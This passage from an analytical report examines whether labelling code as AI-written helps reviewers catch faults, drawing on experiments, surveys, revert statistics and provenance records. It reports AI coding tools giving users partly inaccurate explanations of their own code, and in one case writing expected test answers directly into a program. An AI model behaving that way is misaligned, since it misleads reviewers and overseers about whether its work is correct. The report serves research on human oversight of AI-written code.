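If r is 1.5, the observed ratio falls to 1.30 when 30% of the "human" changes are unlabelled AI work, and to 1.07 when 80% are. A real difference could therefore almost disappear in a project where most developers use AI and few say so. The formula assumes that unlabelled AI work fails as often as labelled AI work. If developers check code more carefully before submitting it as their own, the observed ratio would fall less.

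The mix of tasks can even reverse the result. If AI-written changes fail 1.5 times as often as human ones on every type of task, but developers give AI mostly routine work, AI-written changes could still fail less often overall.

| Author | Routine changes | Changes to the program's logic | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 70% of its work, 0.3% fail | 30% of its work, 3% fail | 1.11% |
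| Human | 20% of their work, 0.2% fail | 80% of their work, 2% fail | 1.64% |

AI's changes would fail 32% less often overall, which is also how much less often Claude Code's commits are reverted. A lower revert rate is therefore compatible with worse code, though this doesn't show that Claude Code's commits are worse than they look.

The size of AI-written changes usually raises their failure rate, because a longer change has more places for a fault. In the small sample described earlier, OpenHands's commits were nearly twice as long as human ones, so a revert rate only 34% higher would mean fewer reverts per line. Failures per pull request are the right measure for a team that assigns reviewers to whole pull requests, but someone who wants to know whether agents write worse code should adjust for length.

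These studies also start after the agent has corrected some of its own mistakes. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) examined the full session records of a 21,000-line tool that Claude wrote without any human code. In 14.3% of the cases where Claude generated code, the project's tests, which Claude also wrote, caught a real error before the commit. Reviewers never see those errors, but the figure suggests that the failure rate of AI-written code depends a lot on which tests the agent ran before committing. Labels don't usually include that information.

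Experiments avoid most of these problems because the researchers set the tasks and decide who gets AI. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 47-person experiment by Perry and colleagues, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. That assistant is several generations older than today's agents. Borg and colleagues tested later maintenance by having new developers extend code that others had written with AI. The experiment found no loss of maintainability, according to He and colleagues.

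### Whether a label helps reviewers find faults

The best evidence that a label helps comes from *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a laboratory study of 28 people, at least 24 of them students. The researchers gave them three small Java projects in which GitHub Copilot had written code with 12 bugs, and told half of them that the code came from Copilot. Of the other 14, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised Copilot had written it.

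The informed group fixed 57.7% of the bugs and the uninformed group 44.6%, a difference of about one and a half bugs out of 12. Informed participants used code-tracing tools 4.6 times per task, versus 2.8 for the uninformed group. Their total gaze fixation time was 23% longer, and they reported more effort. The difference in bugs fixed is just statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.04), but the difference in tool use isn't (p = 0.08).

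There are other reasons for caution. Every participant was repairing code that contained bugs, whereas a reviewer first has to work out whether there are any. The informed group also seemed to use Copilot more during the repairs, which may have helped. Some of the bugs were typical of AI-written code in 2024. In one task Copilot gave a lion feathers, and in another it wrote the expected answers to an example directly into the program. Participants who knew that an AI had written the code could look for mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, so knowing that AI wrote a change may now be less useful to a reviewer deciding where to look.

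A much larger experiment found no benefit. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision labelled as written by a human or an AI. According to Rahman and colleagues, the label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. This experiment is more useful for designing oversight rules than most label experiments because the researchers knew which revisions were wrong. Still, deciding on a small revision takes less work than reviewing a whole pull request, and a label might matter more when there is more to read.

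Butler and colleagues' experiment at Microsoft is consistent with this, because disclosure had no detectable effect on the number of comments and three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs. But the number of comments doesn't show how many bugs the engineers found.

Labelling code as AI-written seems to make reviewers look at it for longer. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers marked some parts as the work of a fictional AI tool. On a complex 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. On very short passages it made no meaningful difference. The label also didn't change how far reviewers' eyes jumped between points, a distance that is shorter in careful line-by-line reading. Khojah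 and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time but were no more thorough. They had planted faults in the files but did not measure who found them, so the study doesn't show whether the extra time was useful.

The interviews suggest why a label might have no consistent effect. Twenty of the 32 participants said they judged all the code by the same criteria. Among the other 12, those who trusted AI more looked for poor style, and those who trusted it less looked for faulty logic. A label could therefore lead two reviewers to look for different kinds of mistake. Fourteen participants used the prompt shown with the label, either to check that the code did what the developer had asked for or to understand it. For them, the prompt may have been more useful than knowing that AI was involved.

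Many reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 43.9% would block an AI-written pull request and 19.4% would block a human-written one. But some reviewers in the eye-tracking study also said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, and their eye movements didn't show it.

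Being stricter can also lead to worse decisions. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) had 111 master's students and 14 professionals choose between two fixes for a security flaw. After each choice, the researchers told participants that a human had written one fix and an AI the other, although AI models had written both, and let them choose again. Most participants ignored this, but those who switched tended to move to the supposedly human fix. The labels were unrelated to the fixes' quality, so switching because of them could not have improved participants' choices on average.

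Researchers who study reviews of AI-written code consider it an open question whether knowing that AI wrote a change helps reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for future work on which kinds of evidence improve the review of AI-written pull requests, and lists provenance records as one candidate.

### What the label adds as AI use spreads

A label could also help a team choose which changes to read closely. If s is the AI share and AI-written changes fail r times as often as others, reviewing only the AI-written ones covers this share of failures:

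share of failures covered = r × s / (r × s + 1 − s)

The table takes r as 1.5, which is an assumption, since the studies don't agree on a ratio.

| AI share of changes | Failures covered by reviewing only AI-written changes | Compared with reviewing as many changes at random |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 1.43 times as many |
| 50% | 60% | 1.20 times as many |
| 90% | 93% | 1.03 times as many |

To cover 93% of failures using the AI label, reviewers would have to check 90% of all changes. The 10% they could skip would still contain 7% of the failures. The label is a weak guide even when AI writes only 10% of changes. The 10% of changes that Meta's best risk model rated riskiest contained 42% of incidents. For an AI label to do as well at that share, AI-written changes would have to fail about 6.6 times as often as human-written ones.

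If the label works by making reviewers more alert, it can help even when it doesn't narrow the search. Suppose the gain of 13 percentage points in Tang and colleagues' study carried over to ordinary review. When AI writes 10% of changes, only 14% of failures are in labelled changes, so reviewers would catch about two percentage points more of all failures. When AI writes 90%, they would catch about 12 points more. But people may stop noticing a label that is on nearly every change, and a company where AI writes that much could get much the same effect by telling reviewers to assume that AI wrote everything.

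How far AI use has spread depends on where one looks and what one counts.

| Where | AI share | What counts as AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1,226 established GitHub repositories, June 2025 to August 2026 (Horikawa and colleagues) | 5.9% of commits | An agent's account or trailer |
| 205 GitHub repositories, August 2026 (Leith) | Median 0%, highest 55.6% of commits | Commits attributed to AI, over the repository's lifetime |
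| 2,135 repositories of AI developers and other organisations with AI projects, mid-2026 (*Comprehension Audits*) | 17% of pull requests | Traceable use of AI to write code |
| The company in He and colleagues' study, April 2026 | About 90% of pull requests | The company's own label |

The first three figures don't count AI use that left no trace, and the lifetime figures also include commits from before coding agents existed. The label is therefore still selective in much of open source, at least as a record of who disclosed AI use, but it no longer is at the company.

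AI companies' own figures use other definitions. In mid-2024, Google's engineers reported that AI completion supplied 50% of code characters, a measure that compared accepted suggestions with typed characters and excluded pasted text. That October, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. The share is almost certainly higher now, but the figures show how much two definitions can differ at one company in one year. Pichai's statement also doesn't make clear whether the engineer who accepted the code was the one who had asked the AI for it or a second person.

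Visible AI use has not brought closer review in the repositories that *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI had a formal review by a human other than the author, and the rate for those with traces was typically about eight percentage points lower. For what the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so the agents don't explain all of the gap. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines have also fallen since early 2024, by 64% on pull requests that used AI and 54% on the rest.

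Human review also became less common at the company in He and colleagues' study. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Among pull requests with the same author, month and size of change, labelled ones were about as likely as others to get a human review. They got 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing, but they didn't go through more rounds of revision. The researchers think this reflects a shortage of reviewers rather than worse code.

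### Facts that could stay useful

When AI writes nine changes in ten, reviewers need a way to tell those nine apart. How closely a person supervised the agent is a good candidate. Suppose agents made 20% of all changes with almost no supervision, and those changes failed three times as often as the rest. Reviewing only that 20% would cover 43% of failures, compared with about 20% if reviewers picked the same number of changes at random. The real ratio is unknown because the studies of reverts and bugs don't record supervision. A company with good tool records could measure it by comparing changes that an agent submitted after a single prompt with changes that a developer tested and revised.

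Reviewers also benefit from knowing whether anyone understands the change. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 29.3% of respondents said unclear ownership was a reason to pause the review of an AI-written pull request, compared with 14.6% for a human-written one. The researchers argue that reviewers need to know who can back up the claims made about the code. The agent's own explanation is not enough. Leith checked what Claude told its user against the software and found that it was right 91.1% of the time when explaining how existing code worked, 89.3% when diagnosing the cause of a problem and 79.4% when proposing a design fix. A submitter who only repeats such explanations will sometimes mislead the reviewer without knowing it. A reviewer can test the submitter's understanding by asking what would happen in an unusual case.

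The name of the model is rarely useful during review, but it may matter later. Suppose a company merges 100,000 changes in a year, of which AI wrote 90,000, and then learns that one version of a model often left out a permission check. If that version wrote 4,000 of the changes and the company recorded which model wrote each one, engineers need to check only those 4,000. With a label that says only "LLM", like the one the Linux kernel project adopted, they would have to check all 90,000. If the flaw has a recognisable form, engineers can search the code for it directly and don't need either record. The model's name helps most with flaws that look different each time and that an ordinary search can't find, such as a missing check.

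Even detailed tool records may not show which model wrote a change. The logs at He and colleagues' company show how much each developer used Cursor and Claude Code every month, but not which model they used. Three major models came out during the study, and the researchers could tell from the release dates only when developers could first have switched to each one. An engineer looking for one model's changes in those logs could rule out only the months before its release.

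The record of provenance also has to stay attached to the code, so Jarmak recommends testing whether it survives review and integration. A company could take a few recent changes, knowing which model wrote them, and try to find them again from the merged code.
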